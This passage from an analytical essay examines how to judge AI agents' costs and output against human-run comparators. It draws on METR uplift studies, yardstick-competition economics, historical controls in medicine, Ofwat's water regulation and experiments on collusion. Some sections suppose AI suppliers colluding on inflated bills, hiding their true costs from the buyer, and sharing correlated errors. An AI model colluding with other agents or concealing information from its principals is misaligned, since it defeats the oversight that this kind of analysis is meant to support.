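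METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, adopted the fixed task. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning, or further training, an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. No one had to give up AI, but because the comparator is a person with an older AI model, the design can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

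Sometimes the comparator is the organisation's own past. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. As The Indian Express reported, it found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR's public findings mention no Anthropic team working without AI against which to check that estimate. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

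### Human baselines with AI inside them

A comparator can also still be called human when the people in it use AI. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, tested how well AI models can build AI agents for businesses. In each test, a model questions a simulated customer about what the business needs, then builds an agent to do a job such as checking suppliers' invoices or rebooking airline passengers. The authors note that tests of AI agents rarely include a baseline without AI, and they recruited people to attempt the same seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. But they let these people use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that produced the AI scores they were compared with.

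The table shows average scores out of 1, from two human attempts at each task and three successful attempts by the model.

| The agent's job | People using Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Recording customer calls | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Finding policy violations | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline bookings | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from sales records | 0.60 | 0.65 |
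| Retail banking | 0.15 | 0.09 |

This is a reasonable way to find out what a person adds to Opus 4.8. For instance, the people drew out 83% of the customer's requirements, while the best model tested drew out 65%. But faults in Opus 4.8 may affect both columns. Everyone did badly at banking, perhaps because it was hard, as the participants' difficulty ratings suggest, or because Opus 4.8 is bad at something the task needs. Either would make the scores in the two columns rise and fall together, as they tend to. Testing people without AI would help show which explanation is right, though it would take more than two attempts.

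An insurer would have the same difficulty if its regional team began using AI agents. Suppose, as before, that the agents could settle a claim for £50 but charge £90, and that people charge £100. The true overcharge is £40. Now the team starts sending half of its claims to the same agents at £90 each, so its average bill falls to

(£100 + £90) / 2 = £95.

An insurer that knows about this can halve the usual £50 gap between people and AI agents to £25. It subtracts £25 from the team's bill, puts the lowest possible cost of a claim at £70, and estimates the overcharge at £20. The comparison misses half of the overcharge because half of the team's claims now include it. This is shared agency loss, or agency loss common to all the compared units.

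If the team hides what it is doing, the insurer still subtracts £50 and estimates the overcharge at £45, which is close to the truth, but only by luck. If the agents had charged an honest £50, the team's average bill would have been £75, and the insurer would have accused the supplier of overcharging by £25.

The size of the problem depends on how people use AI. If a handler uses it to correct spelling, the agents' faults hardly affect the team's bill. The insurer needs to know which claims the team passed to AI agents and which agents it used, neither of which an organisation chart will show.

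### Losing the skill

Even a team that still does some work by hand may do it less well than it once did. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark anything suspicious in the camera's picture. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021.

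After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the software's help, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared three months of these unassisted colonoscopies with those from the three months before the software arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the earlier period and 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the later one, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall.

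The doctors may have started relying on the software to catch what they missed. But the study was observational, so other things could have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the centres carried out almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had never used the software. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to get into the habit of watching less carefully.

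The study needed its own comparator. If the authors had also followed similar centres without AI over the same six months, they could have filtered out anything that affected all the centres, such as a seasonal change in the patients. But to account for a rise in workload that happened only where AI arrived, they would have needed centres that became busier without it.

If the effect is real, an insurer should be careful about asking people to work with AI agents on most days and without them on a few. People who lost practice would raise the team's bill and mislead the insurer just as slack workers would. Handlers who never use AI agents would at least stay in practice. METR's trials may have had the same weakness, because each developer switched between working with and without AI. If some had become slower without AI, the trials would have overstated how much time AI saved them. This bias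 would be opposite to the one caused by withheld tasks, and nobody knows how large it is.

### Left with the unusual work

The developers in METR's study probably held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Similarly, when a company sends AI agents all the tasks they do well, a human-run unit can be left with the tasks that suit AI less.

Suppose four in five claims are ordinary and cost £80 each for people to handle, while the rest involve a dispute and cost £180. A human team that handles the usual mix has an average cost of £100. If AI agents take over all the ordinary claims, the team's average rises to £180, though nobody is working any worse. The insurer can correct for this if it still has the team's cost for each type of claim, much as Medicare can split a diagnosis group by severity. But it has no new human figure for ordinary claims, the only ones the agents now handle.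 The cost of disputed claims might reflect changes that affect both types, such as a rise in repair prices, but not changes that affect ordinary claims alone. To keep the comparison, the insurer would have to send the team a random sample of all claims, including many that the agents could settle more cheaply.

AI can also change which work gets done. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken much longer by hand, but it isn't very important, and the researcher might not have built it without AI. If so, comparing against the hours it would have taken by hand exaggerates how much time AI saved.

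Epoch AI, a research institute, ran into this problem when it estimated the time that AI saves software engineers. It had no comparison with engineers working without AI, so it asked language models to judge how long the work would otherwise have taken. It treats the answers as noisy and as an upper limit, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) works through an estimate that starts instead from the jobs people did before AI. In that estimate, Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, which makes it five times as fast. If such tasks account for about 11% of the economy's costs, a standard formula in economics gives a gain in total output of roughly

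0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 17%.

METR thinks even this is probably too high, because the fivefold speed-up comes from the requests people chose to bring to Claude. The choice of tasks matters this much because people with AI now do a different mix of work from people without it. Some of what AI now produces may never have had a human-run comparator.

### How many human-run units are left?

Businesses that use AI agents often don't compare them with people or ordinary software. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in use or in a pilot. Only 39% of those answering for such agents had compared them with a non-agentic baseline, which could be either people or software. Another 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed. Since the 39% includes comparisons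 with software, the share that compared agents with people may be lower.

Baselines may be missing for reasons other than the closure of human-run units. One company's agent for human-resources work replaced a mix of people and older software, which would be hard to compare with the agent alone. Other agents took on background tasks that were secondary to employees' main jobs, so there may never have been a separate team to compare them with. Still, 72% of practitioners said they had built agents partly to reduce the hours people spend on tasks, so some human teams have probably shrunk.

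People still supervised most of these agents. Pan and colleagues found that 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of practitioners relied on people to check the results. Many companies therefore still employed people who knew the work, even if those people had stopped doing it unaided. The researchers collected the data from April to November 2025, largely through events and their own contacts, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. More capable agents released since then may need less supervision.

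Across the US economy, most firms don't report using AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 22% of firms were using it in July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). The share whose work is run by AI agents must be smaller, because a firm counts as a user even if it only drafts emails with a chatbot.

This suggests that many human-run units remain, but a count of firms can overstate or understate the number of useful comparators. Some firms without AI do unrelated work, and an insurer can't judge its claims agents by a hairdresser's costs. The count also doesn't measure how much of each trade's work is done by firms that use AI. A few large insurers could hand most of a country's claims to AI agents while hundreds of small ones carried on as before. But the count can also miss useful comparators, because a firm that uses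 AI in its marketing department may still have a claims department that doesn't.

Even in software, researchers can still find firms to compare. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared each firm's change after adoption with the change over the same period in firms that hadn't yet adopted. If output rose by 20% among adopters and by 5% among the others, they would attribute 15 percentage points to AI and treat the rest as a common shock. They found that AI assistants and AI agents both raised coding productivity, but that only part of the gain reached the finished software. With agents, this was partly because people took longer to review the code.

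The method is close to yardstick competition, and it loses an unassisted comparator each time a firm adopts AI. Once every firm has adopted it, none is left to show what the following year would have been like without AI. Individual developers may work without AI for longer than whole firms do. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes another recent study that could still compare developers who use AI tools with developers who don't.

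Employers also have their own reasons to keep people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer that sees such results is unlikely to dismiss everyone who does the work, though it may well want them to use AI.

The insurer needs only a few of these firms to keep using human teams. When it is mainly unsure how much cheaper AI agents should be than people, it learns nearly as much from one well-matched human team as from four. That team must handle ordinary claims without AI agents, stay in practice and report its costs honestly. There are still plenty of programmers, but METR struggled to find enough who would do even half their work without AI for $50 an hour.

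## Can past human figures replace a live comparator?

An insurer that closes its last human claims team still has the team's records. It knows what people charged for an average claim in the final year and perhaps in the ten years before that. The records cost almost nothing to keep, and nobody has to persuade a claims handler to work without AI. But if a storm season makes this year's claims harder, the old figures, unlike a live team's, won't reflect it.

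### How an old figure decays

In the two-bill model, θ is the lowest cost at which AI agents could have settled this year's average claim. When the gap between human and AI costs was known, comparison with a live human team cut the standard deviation of the insurer's estimate of θ from £30 to about £9.50 (a fall in variance from 900 to 90).

Suppose the team then closes. How much its last figure says about next year depends on how closely one year's θ resembles the next. Take a correlation of 0.9. If θ is £10 above its long-run average this year, the insurer should expect it to be £9 above the average next year, plus or minus whatever is new. For θ to vary as much in every year as it always has, the new part must have a variance of

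900 − 0.9² × 900 = 171.

One year after the team closes, the insurer's variance is therefore 0.9² × 90 + 171 = 243.9, an uncertainty of about £15.60. Repeating the step k times gives

variance = 900 − 0.9^(2k) × 810.

The live figure removed 810 of the original 900, and this reduction shrinks by 19% with each further year. The table assumes, as before, that the AI agents charge £90 and that the insurer's best estimate of θ is £50.

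| Years since the last human figure | Uncertainty about the overcharge | Chance that the work really did cost £90 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (live comparator) | £9.50 | less than 0.01% |
| 1 | £15.60 | 0.5% |
| 3 | £21.70 | 3% |
| 5 | £24.90 | 5% |
| 10 | £28.30 | 8% |
| No human figure | £30 | 9% |

After three years, more than half of the benefit, measured in pounds of uncertainty, has gone. A longer run of records hardly slows this loss. If the insurer had human figures for every year before the closure, its uncertainty one year after the closure would be about £15.10, instead of £15.60 with only the last year's figures. Even if it knew last year's θ exactly, its uncertainty about this year's would still be £13.10, because part of this year's θ arises after the records stop.

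The correlation of 0.9 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.99, a five-year-old figure leaves an uncertainty of about £12.90, which is still quite useful. At 0.5, even a one-year-old figure leaves £26.40, which is barely better than having no figure. An insurer with a long series of human costs could estimate the correlation from them, but this assumes that costs still move from year to year as they did when people handled the claims.

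The formula also favours old figures by assuming that θ varies around a constant average of £50. If AI agents keep getting cheaper, that average will fall, and an old human figure provides no information about how far.

### When the mix of work changes

So far the old figure has only become less precise. It can also become wrong in a particular direction.

Take the earlier team that charged £80 for ordinary claims and £180 for disputed ones, or £100 on average when one claim in five involved a dispute. After it closes, disputes become more common, and two claims in five now involve one. People would charge

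0.6 × £80 + 0.4 × £180 = £120

for the new mix. If AI agents could do either kind of claim for £50 less, the lowest possible AI cost has risen from £50 to £70, so a bill of £90 contains a £20 overcharge. The insurer, still using the old £100, puts it at £40.

Ten more years of records from before the change would make the insurer more certain that the old average was £100, but the estimate would still be £20 out. Statisticians call this error bias. It is more dangerous than noise here because an insurer with a large archive will feel confident. The bias can also favour the supplier. If disputes had fallen to one claim in ten, people would charge £90, and a benchmark of £100 would hide £10 of any overcharge.

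### Past patients as controls

Medicine has compared old and live benchmarks more directly than any other field. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or the usual one, so both groups are treated in the same hospitals during the same months. The patients who get the usual treatment, called controls, are a live comparator. A cheaper design gives everyone the new treatment and compares their results with the records of earlier patients, called historical controls.

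Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982), in *Randomized Versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials*, found six treatments, including coronary artery surgery, that researchers had tested both in randomised trials and in trials that used historical controls. The new treatment did better in 44 of the 56 trials with historical controls (79%) but in only 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%).

Patients who got the new treatment did about equally well under both designs. The difference in results came mostly from the controls, since past patients generally did worse than patients randomly assigned to usual care. Adjusting for known differences in patients' prognosis, where the records allowed it, changed little. Doctors may have chosen patients for the new treatment who were healthier than the past patients in ways the records did not capture.

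Sacks and colleagues did not conclude that every randomised trial was right. Many were small, and a small trial can miss a real benefit. The six treatments were also not a random selection from medicine. But small trials alone wouldn't explain why the past controls did worse. If the insurer compares AI agents with an old human figure, the agents will probably look too good, because people working today might also have better software and clearer claim forms.

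Pocock (1976) was more willing to use past patients. In *The Combination of Randomized and Historical Controls in Clinical Trials*, he accepted them if they had received the same precisely defined standard treatment as the new controls, in a recent study with the same eligibility rules. Researchers had to have judged the results in the same way, and the patients had to be similar in the characteristics that matter. The same organisation had to have run the earlier study, with largely the same investigators, and there had to be no other reason to expect the two groups to differ.

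An insurer could meet several of these conditions. It can keep the same definition of a settled claim and the same accounting rules, and check that the mix of claims is similar. The last condition is harder to meet because an insurer usually brings in AI agents together with new forms, new software and new instructions about which claims to contest, any of which could have changed what people would charge. Pocock also proposed using past patients to supplement current controls rather than replace them.

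### Water productivity before and after 2008

Regulators have argued about the same problem. Every five years Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, decides how much each of 16 regional companies may collect from customers. It does this partly through ordinary yardstick competition, comparing the companies' costs and expecting the less efficient ones to catch up with a company three quarters of the way up the efficiency ranking.

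Ofwat sets allowances in advance, so it also has to forecast how fast even the best companies could improve. Shleifer's payment doesn't need this forecast, which Ofwat calls the frontier shift. For 2025 to 2030 Ofwat chose 1% a year, which reduces the allowance for a £100 cost to about £95.10 after five years.

Ofwat drew the figure partly from the productivity of other industries between 1996 and 2019, measured as output relative to all the labour, capital and materials used. Water UK, the companies' trade body, objected that British productivity growth had broken down after the financial crisis of 2007–08 and never recovered. In its submission to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which hears such disputes, Water UK (2025) argued that Ofwat should give more weight to the years since the crisis.

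Ofwat had replied that good practice is to measure productivity over whole business cycles, and that 1996 to 2019 was the clearest recent one. It also thought the slowdown need not fully affect water companies. Water UK answered that the Treasury had dated the cycle differently, from 1997 to 2006. It added that if water companies were insulated from the rest of the economy, the good years before the crisis would be no better a guide to them than the bad years after it. This argument also counts against Water UK's preferred period.

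The choice of industries mattered too. Ofwat used two groups, a broad one with average growth of 0.6% a year and one of the four best performers with 1.7%. According to Water UK, chemicals alone pulled up the second average, growing by 2.5% a year while the other three industries grew by 1%.

The 1% figure also persisted because of precedent. Oxera's *CMA PR24 water redeterminations* (2026) describes how Ofwat and Ofgem, the energy regulator, had each cited the other's use of 1% to support its own. Oxera is a consultancy that advised two of the companies in the dispute, so it was not neutral, but the risk it describes is general. An old benchmark can look well supported because many people have used it, even if they all took it from the same source.

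Five companies took their cases to the CMA. Its *Water PR24 References Final Determinations* (March 2026) set the frontier shift at 0.7% a year, within the 0.5% to 0.8% that the companies had asked for. Oxera puts the effect at about £330 million in extra allowances for the five, nearly three quarters of the total increase in what they may spend.

The CMA first had to estimate how water companies' productivity had changed in recent years. The national accounts don't show the industry separately, so the CMA used statistical models of the companies' running costs, as its *Water PR24 References Provisional Determinations Volume 5* (2025) explains. By Oxera's account, the CMA found roughly no growth since 2012, much like the economy as a whole. It then asked whether water companies were likely to do better or worse than the rest of the economy over the next five years. Ofwat had pointed to AI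 and smart meters as sources of savings, while the companies pointed to underinvestment and the cost of working with new contractors. In its provisional decision, the CMA found no convincing reason to expect a large difference, so it gave weight to official forecasts for the whole economy. It added that other regulators might reach different conclusions if the data or forecasts changed.

Ofwat objected that the provisional 0.7% might leave customers paying for inefficiency, but the CMA kept it. The objection is serious because flat productivity since 2012 could mean either that nothing more was possible or that all the companies had become equally slack. A figure taken from the companies' own recent record can't show which is true, because it includes any agency loss the companies share. The CMA's comparison with the wider economy helps, but productivity could be flat in the companies and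 in the economy for different reasons.

An insurer that has moved to AI agents faces a similar choice. It can use human figures from before the break, which may no longer describe the work, or current figures, which come from the agents it is trying to judge.

### Human results recorded once

AI researchers often measure people once and then compare successive AI models with those results. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. It then summarised each model by its time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

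These human times don't go out of date the way an insurer's records do, because each task keeps the same files, instructions and test of success. If a task took an unaided programmer four hours in 2024, it should take a similar programmer about four hours now. METR has in effect removed the common shocks by keeping the tasks fixed. But the comparison covers only those tasks, which gradually become less representative of the work that programmers currently do.

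The human times also depend on who did the task. On some tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. In the two-bill model, this makes the gap between people and AI agents highly uncertain, and that uncertainty was already present when METR recorded the times.

For the longest tasks, METR has measured few human times and relies largely on estimates. Timing someone for several days is expensive, and many attempts end without a result. Yet as AI models improve, these tasks become the most important for telling models apart. Past records can't supply the missing times, so METR would have to find skilled people willing to spend days on a task without AI. In its developer trial, some programmers were reluctant to do that even for a few hours.

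Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, reused finished work instead of times. They gathered 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. AI agents get the same brief and files, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find the result at least as good as the freelancer's. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. That score is too old to describe current agents, but the freelancers' work used for comparison has not changed.

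Past projects work well for judging quality, because a good floor plan from 2025 is still a good floor plan. The prices freelancers charged for them are a poorer guide, because freelancers who now use AI may charge much less for the same plan. The finished projects also form a ceiling, as the human benchmark does for claims.

### The ratchet effect

As human records age, an insurer will be tempted to use the AI agents' own record instead, setting next year's price from this year's bill. A supplier that expects this has a reason to hide its true cost. Suppose it could settle claims for £50 each but has been charging £90. If it lowers its bill to £50 now, it will never get £90 again. Over a three-year relationship, hiding the true cost is worth 3 × £40 = £120 to the supplier for each claim it handles per year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which a party holds back today because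 good results will raise tomorrow's target.

A closed human record at least avoids this fault, since nothing the supplier does now can change it. A live comparator avoids it too, and Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003) proved in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* that a regulator can also remove the ratchet effect altogether if it has two firms whose costs are correlated.

In the model, each firm has a low or high cost that stays the same from year to year and that only the firm knows. The regulator can't promise to ignore what it learns, so once a firm admits to a low cost, the regulator will pay it only that cost in every later year. The proof consists of finding first-year payments that still make honesty worthwhile.

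Suppose the low cost is £50 and the high cost £90, and that each firm has an 80% chance of being the same type as the other. A firm that reports £50 gets £50. A firm that reports £90 gets £90, plus or minus an adjustment that depends on the other firm's report:

- If the other firm also reports £90, it gets a bonus of £40.
- If the other firm reports £50, it pays a penalty of £160.

A high-cost firm expects the other firm to have a high cost too, so its average adjustment is 0.8 × £40 − 0.2 × £160 = £0, and it loses nothing by telling the truth. A low-cost firm that pretends to have a high cost will probably find the other firm reporting £50. Its average adjustment is 0.2 × £40 − 0.8 × £160 = −£120, which cancels its whole gain from lying over the three years. If the regulator makes both adjustments slightly larger, lying loses money.

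After the first year the regulator knows the costs and simply pays them. "It is enough to put the firm to the yardstick test once," Faure-Grimaud and Reiche write. They suggest this may be why regulators seem to use yardstick contracts so rarely and cost reimbursement so often.

The result holds for any number of years and any nonzero correlation, but weak correlation makes the adjustments very large. If each firm has only a 55% chance of matching the other, the bonus has to be £540 and the penalty £660, on a claim that costs at most £90. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche assume that firms don't mind risk and can pay whatever they owe, which they think is reasonable for large utilities with many shareholders. If a firm's losses are capped, a series of one-year contracts no longer works. A long-term contract still does, even if the two sides can renegotiate it, because it can spread the payments over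 time.

Other work they cite points to further limits. Firms may collude over their reports. And if firms have to invest to lower their costs, a regulator that takes all their profit leaves them little reason to do so, unless it commits to its payments beforehand.

A human-run unit might be able to provide the test. This is an inference, since the theorem concerns two regulated firms, but the proof relies on the second report being correlated with the first firm's cost. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche suggest that a supervisor's observation of an agent might work similarly. An insurer might therefore use its human team to test the AI supplier once, in the team's last year, and rely on the answer afterwards.

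The weak point is the assumption that costs never change. If the lowest possible cost of AI work halves in two years, only the supplier will know the new figure, and the insurer will no longer have a human team to test it against. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche offer one way round this. By signing a long-term contract now, a regulator with no second firm today can still remove the ratchet effect if a firm with correlated costs might enter later. The insurer could similarly sign a contract that adjusts past payments if it ever reopens a human team, but a supplier would take that seriously only if the insurer could plausibly find the people.

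### Where old figures are good enough

Plenty of work changes slowly. If a claims department has handled the same kinds of windscreen damage at about the same cost for twenty years, the correlation between years may be close to 0.99, and a figure from five years ago is nearly as good as a live one. Tasks that don't change at all, like METR's, are an extreme case.

The insurer can also adjust for changes in the mix of work if it recorded the cost of each type of claim. It can re-weight the old figures to match the new mix, much as Waymo re-weights human crash rates. The insurer should collect this detail before the team closes. Re-weighting can't help if disputed claims have themselves become harder, or if people never settled a particular kind of claim.

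The most reliable repair is to measure a few claims again. Suppose that three years after closing the team, the insurer pays experienced people to settle a random sample of this year's claims, a quarter as many as the team used to handle. If the noise in the team's figure came from the luck of individual cases, a quarter of the claims means twice the noise, or £20 instead of £10. Adding the precisions as before gives

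1/469.5 + 1/400 ≈ 1/216,

where 469.5 is the variance left by the three-year-old figure. The uncertainty falls from £21.70 to about £14.70. With the sample and no old figure at all, it would be about £16.60. Most of the improvement comes from the new sample, and the archive contributes about £2.

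## Can AI-run units serve as comparators for one another?

An insurer that can't find people to settle even a sample of its claims could hire a second AI supplier and compare the two bills. Shleifer's model requires units to do similar work under similar conditions and set their costs independently, but it doesn't require them to be human. AI-run units may well meet the similarity condition better than any human team could.

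### Copies as comparators

When the insurer used a human team as the comparator, its main difficulty was d, the gap between what people and AI agents ought to cost. Two units running similar AI agents should have nearly the same lowest possible cost, so d is close to zero and stays there as the technology improves. The insurer couldn't tell from a human team's £100 a claim that an AI supplier's £45 bill should have been about £12, but it could easily see that the bill was too high if a second AI supplier charged £15.

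Comparing an AI unit with a second one also filters out shocks that don't affect human teams, such as a rise in the price of computing. The insurer can send both units the same thousand claims, so that neither gets a harder set by chance. It could do the same with a human team, but it would pay human rates for the duplicated work.

The economist Robin Hanson gives a more general reason for optimism in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, which responds to the fear that people will lose so much through poor control of more capable AI systems that they end up worse off. Hanson thinks it more plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the work, so that an insurer that gets twice as much value from its agents also loses about twice as much. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still tend to produce modest losses. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch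 choosing someone to manage the kingdom, where it is far from obvious that the child does worse when the candidates are cleverer.

The models are less reassuring than this suggests, because they rarely include a principal who is less capable than the agent and usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which the monarch may not. Their results also depend heavily on the details of each situation. If no model has produced runaway losses, the reason may be that nobody has modelled the situation in which they would occur.

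Competition is a better reason to expect small losses. A supplier can copy an AI agent far more easily than an employer can train a second claims handler, so an agent that keeps too much for itself should be easy to replace. Hanson likewise lists uniqueness among the things that make agents hard to control. But he also lists actions hidden from other agents as well as from the principal, and easy coordination between agents, and copies could have both of these problems.

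### Waste that every unit shares

Suppose the insurer hires three AI suppliers to settle similar claims, and they charge £118, £120 and £122 a claim, although AI agents could have done the work for £100. Because each price is within 2% of the average, the insurer would probably conclude that all three suppliers are reasonably efficient.

To see what went wrong, split each unit's agency loss into two parts. Let m be the part that all the units share and u the part that is particular to one of them. Then

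AI agents' bill = θ + m + u,

where θ is again the lowest possible cost. Here θ is £100, m is £20, and u is −£2, £0 and £2. If the insurer subtracts one supplier's bill from another's, both θ and m cancel:

bill₁ − bill₂ = u₁ − u₂.

The insurer learns which supplier is cheaper and by how much, but nothing about m, the £20 of shared waste. It can't distinguish this shared agency loss from a common shock, because the bills would have been identical in a hard year with θ at £120 and no shared waste. Hiring thirty suppliers wouldn't help, because the average bill would only estimate θ + m more precisely.

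Voters who judge their government against its neighbours can face a similar problem. *Yardstick Competition, Corruption, and Electoral Incentives* (2008) shows in a model that such comparisons may not limit what politicians take for themselves, although the prospect of further elections restrains them more than a single comparison does.

The insurer can estimate m using a comparator from outside the group, provided that it doesn't have the same fault. If a human team charges £150 a claim and the insurer knows that people cost £50 more than AI agents at their best, θ must be about £100 and the suppliers are wasting about £20. As before, this depends on knowing d. If d is uncertain by £25 and the team's bill has £10 of noise, the estimate of m is uncertain by about £27, which is more than the £20 of waste. An older claims program that follows fixed rules might also serve as the outside comparator,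 if the insurer knows how its costs differ from those of the AI agents.

But the insurer may not need to see m to get rid of it. If it pays each supplier the average bill of the other two, as Shleifer proposed, the first supplier to remove the shared waste keeps the saving. So shared waste should survive mainly where the suppliers agree to keep it, or where none of them can find or fix it.

### Suppliers that coordinate

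*Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two firms whose costs are always equal. Both firms know whether conditions are good or bad, and the regulator asks each of them. If both say conditions are bad when they are good, each keeps the difference between the higher costs the regulator assumes and its actual costs. If their answers conflict, the regulator can tell that the firm reporting bad conditions lied, because no firm gains by claiming that bad conditions are good.

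In an invented example, two suppliers that both lie in a good year each gain £20 a claim. If the insurer only fines a supplier it catches lying, each supplier does best by being honest when the other is honest and by lying when the other lies. Both outcomes are stable, so both suppliers may end up lying. If the insurer also pays £50 to a supplier that tells the truth while the other lies, honesty is better in a single year whatever the other does. Over several good years it may not be, because a supplier that tells the truth collects £50 once and ends the arrangement, while one that keeps lying collects £20 every year and has collected more by the end of the third.

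A larger reward makes collusion harder to sustain, but Chong and Huet doubt that a large enough reward would be realistic. The reward also has an upper limit, because beyond some point firms would claim that a bad year was good to collect it. They therefore consider auctioning the right to serve each market for a fixed period. Firms that might quietly tolerate each other's high costs are tempted to bid for both markets. In the model, the auctions make collusion harder if the contracts are long enough and the firms are moderately patient, but may help the firms collude if they are very impatient.

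Chong and Huet gave the firms identical costs because this favours collusion. The similarity that makes it easy for the insurer to compare two AI suppliers also makes it easier for the suppliers to settle on the same inflated figure.

Collusion is more limited in other models. Tangerås (2002), in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, considered firms that must agree before they learn their costs and can't communicate afterwards. Collusion then harms society only if the firms can commit to paying one another. In Chong and Huet's model, firms need no such payments because the prospect of future gains keeps them colluding. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Tangerås found that collusion is costly even when what the firms know is almost perfectly correlated, which is when comparing honest firms works best.

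### The Groningen experiments

Experiments can measure how often people collude. In *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015) had students at the University of Groningen's laboratory act as managers of regulated companies. In the first part, 132 students played in pairs for at least 20 rounds, with one company in each pair twice the size of the other. In each round, the two players could chat anonymously, then each privately chose a cost level from 1 to 20, and a formula set their prices.

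Players earned the profit on each unit plus a "managerial benefit", which represents the easier life of a manager who doesn't chase savings and was highest at a cost of 12. When each company's price equalled the other's cost, as in Shleifer's scheme, players earned 6 points per unit each if both chose 12, and about 1 point each if both chose 1. If one chose 1 and the other chose 12, the first earned about 12 points per unit and the second lost 5. So each player earned more by cutting costs, whatever the other did, but both earned more if neither cut costs than if both did.

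Dijkstra and colleagues compared four formulas.

| What sets a company's price | Predicted price without collusion | Average price | Cases in which both chose 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other company's cost | 1.00 | 9.80 | 56% |
| Average cost of both, weighted by size | 6.67 | 10.76 | 43% |
| Average cost of both, unweighted | 6.00 | 10.99 | 71% |
| Lowest cost of the two | 12.00 | 11.65 | 92% |

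Shleifer's formula produced the lowest average price, but it was still far above 1. A manager whose company recovered its own costs would choose 12. Compared with that, the formula saved 2.2 of a possible 11 points, or a fifth.

The last formula, in which the lowest cost in the industry sets everyone's price, sounds the toughest but did worst. A company that cuts its cost below the rest also cuts its own price, so it gains nothing from going first. Even players who aren't colluding may then stay at 12, which means the 92% partly reflects the formula.

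The second part of the study tested two of the formulas on 423 students, some in groups of three, across five arrangements of company sizes. Under Shleifer's formula, every player in the group chose 12 in 68% of cases when the companies were equal in size and in 43% when they weren't. This fits the theory that similar firms collude more easily, though size was the only difference tested.

*Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2003) proposed that companies collude more readily the less they earn by competing. Dijkstra and colleagues report that the paper's experiment used two companies of equal size and found higher prices under Shleifer's formula than under an average of both companies' costs. The Groningen study found a small difference in the same direction for pairs of equal size, but it could have been chance. Across all the arrangements in the Groningen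 study, Shleifer's formula gave slightly lower prices, 9.71 against 10.32.

Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that collusion is a real risk but generally doesn't cancel the benefits of yardstick competition. The students in their experiment could discuss costs before every round without penalty, whereas companies that did the same would usually be breaking the law, so the experiment probably overstates the risk of collusion among companies. It provides almost no evidence about how often AI agents would collude, because every player was a person.

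### Agents that make the same mistakes

AI agents can share a fault without coordinating. If three suppliers' agents misread the same clause in a policy, all three will pay claims the insurer doesn't owe.

Suppose two AI agents each decide whether to pay or refuse the same claims, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18% of claims, and the insurer can examine those. If instead they are both wrong on the same 6% and each is wrong alone on another 4%, they will disagree on only 8%. An insurer that wrongly treats their mistakes as unrelated will then estimate each agent's error rate at about 4%. If it examines only the claims on which they disagree, it will miss the mistakes they share.

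Several studies have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers that 71 language models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of results, from 349 models, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

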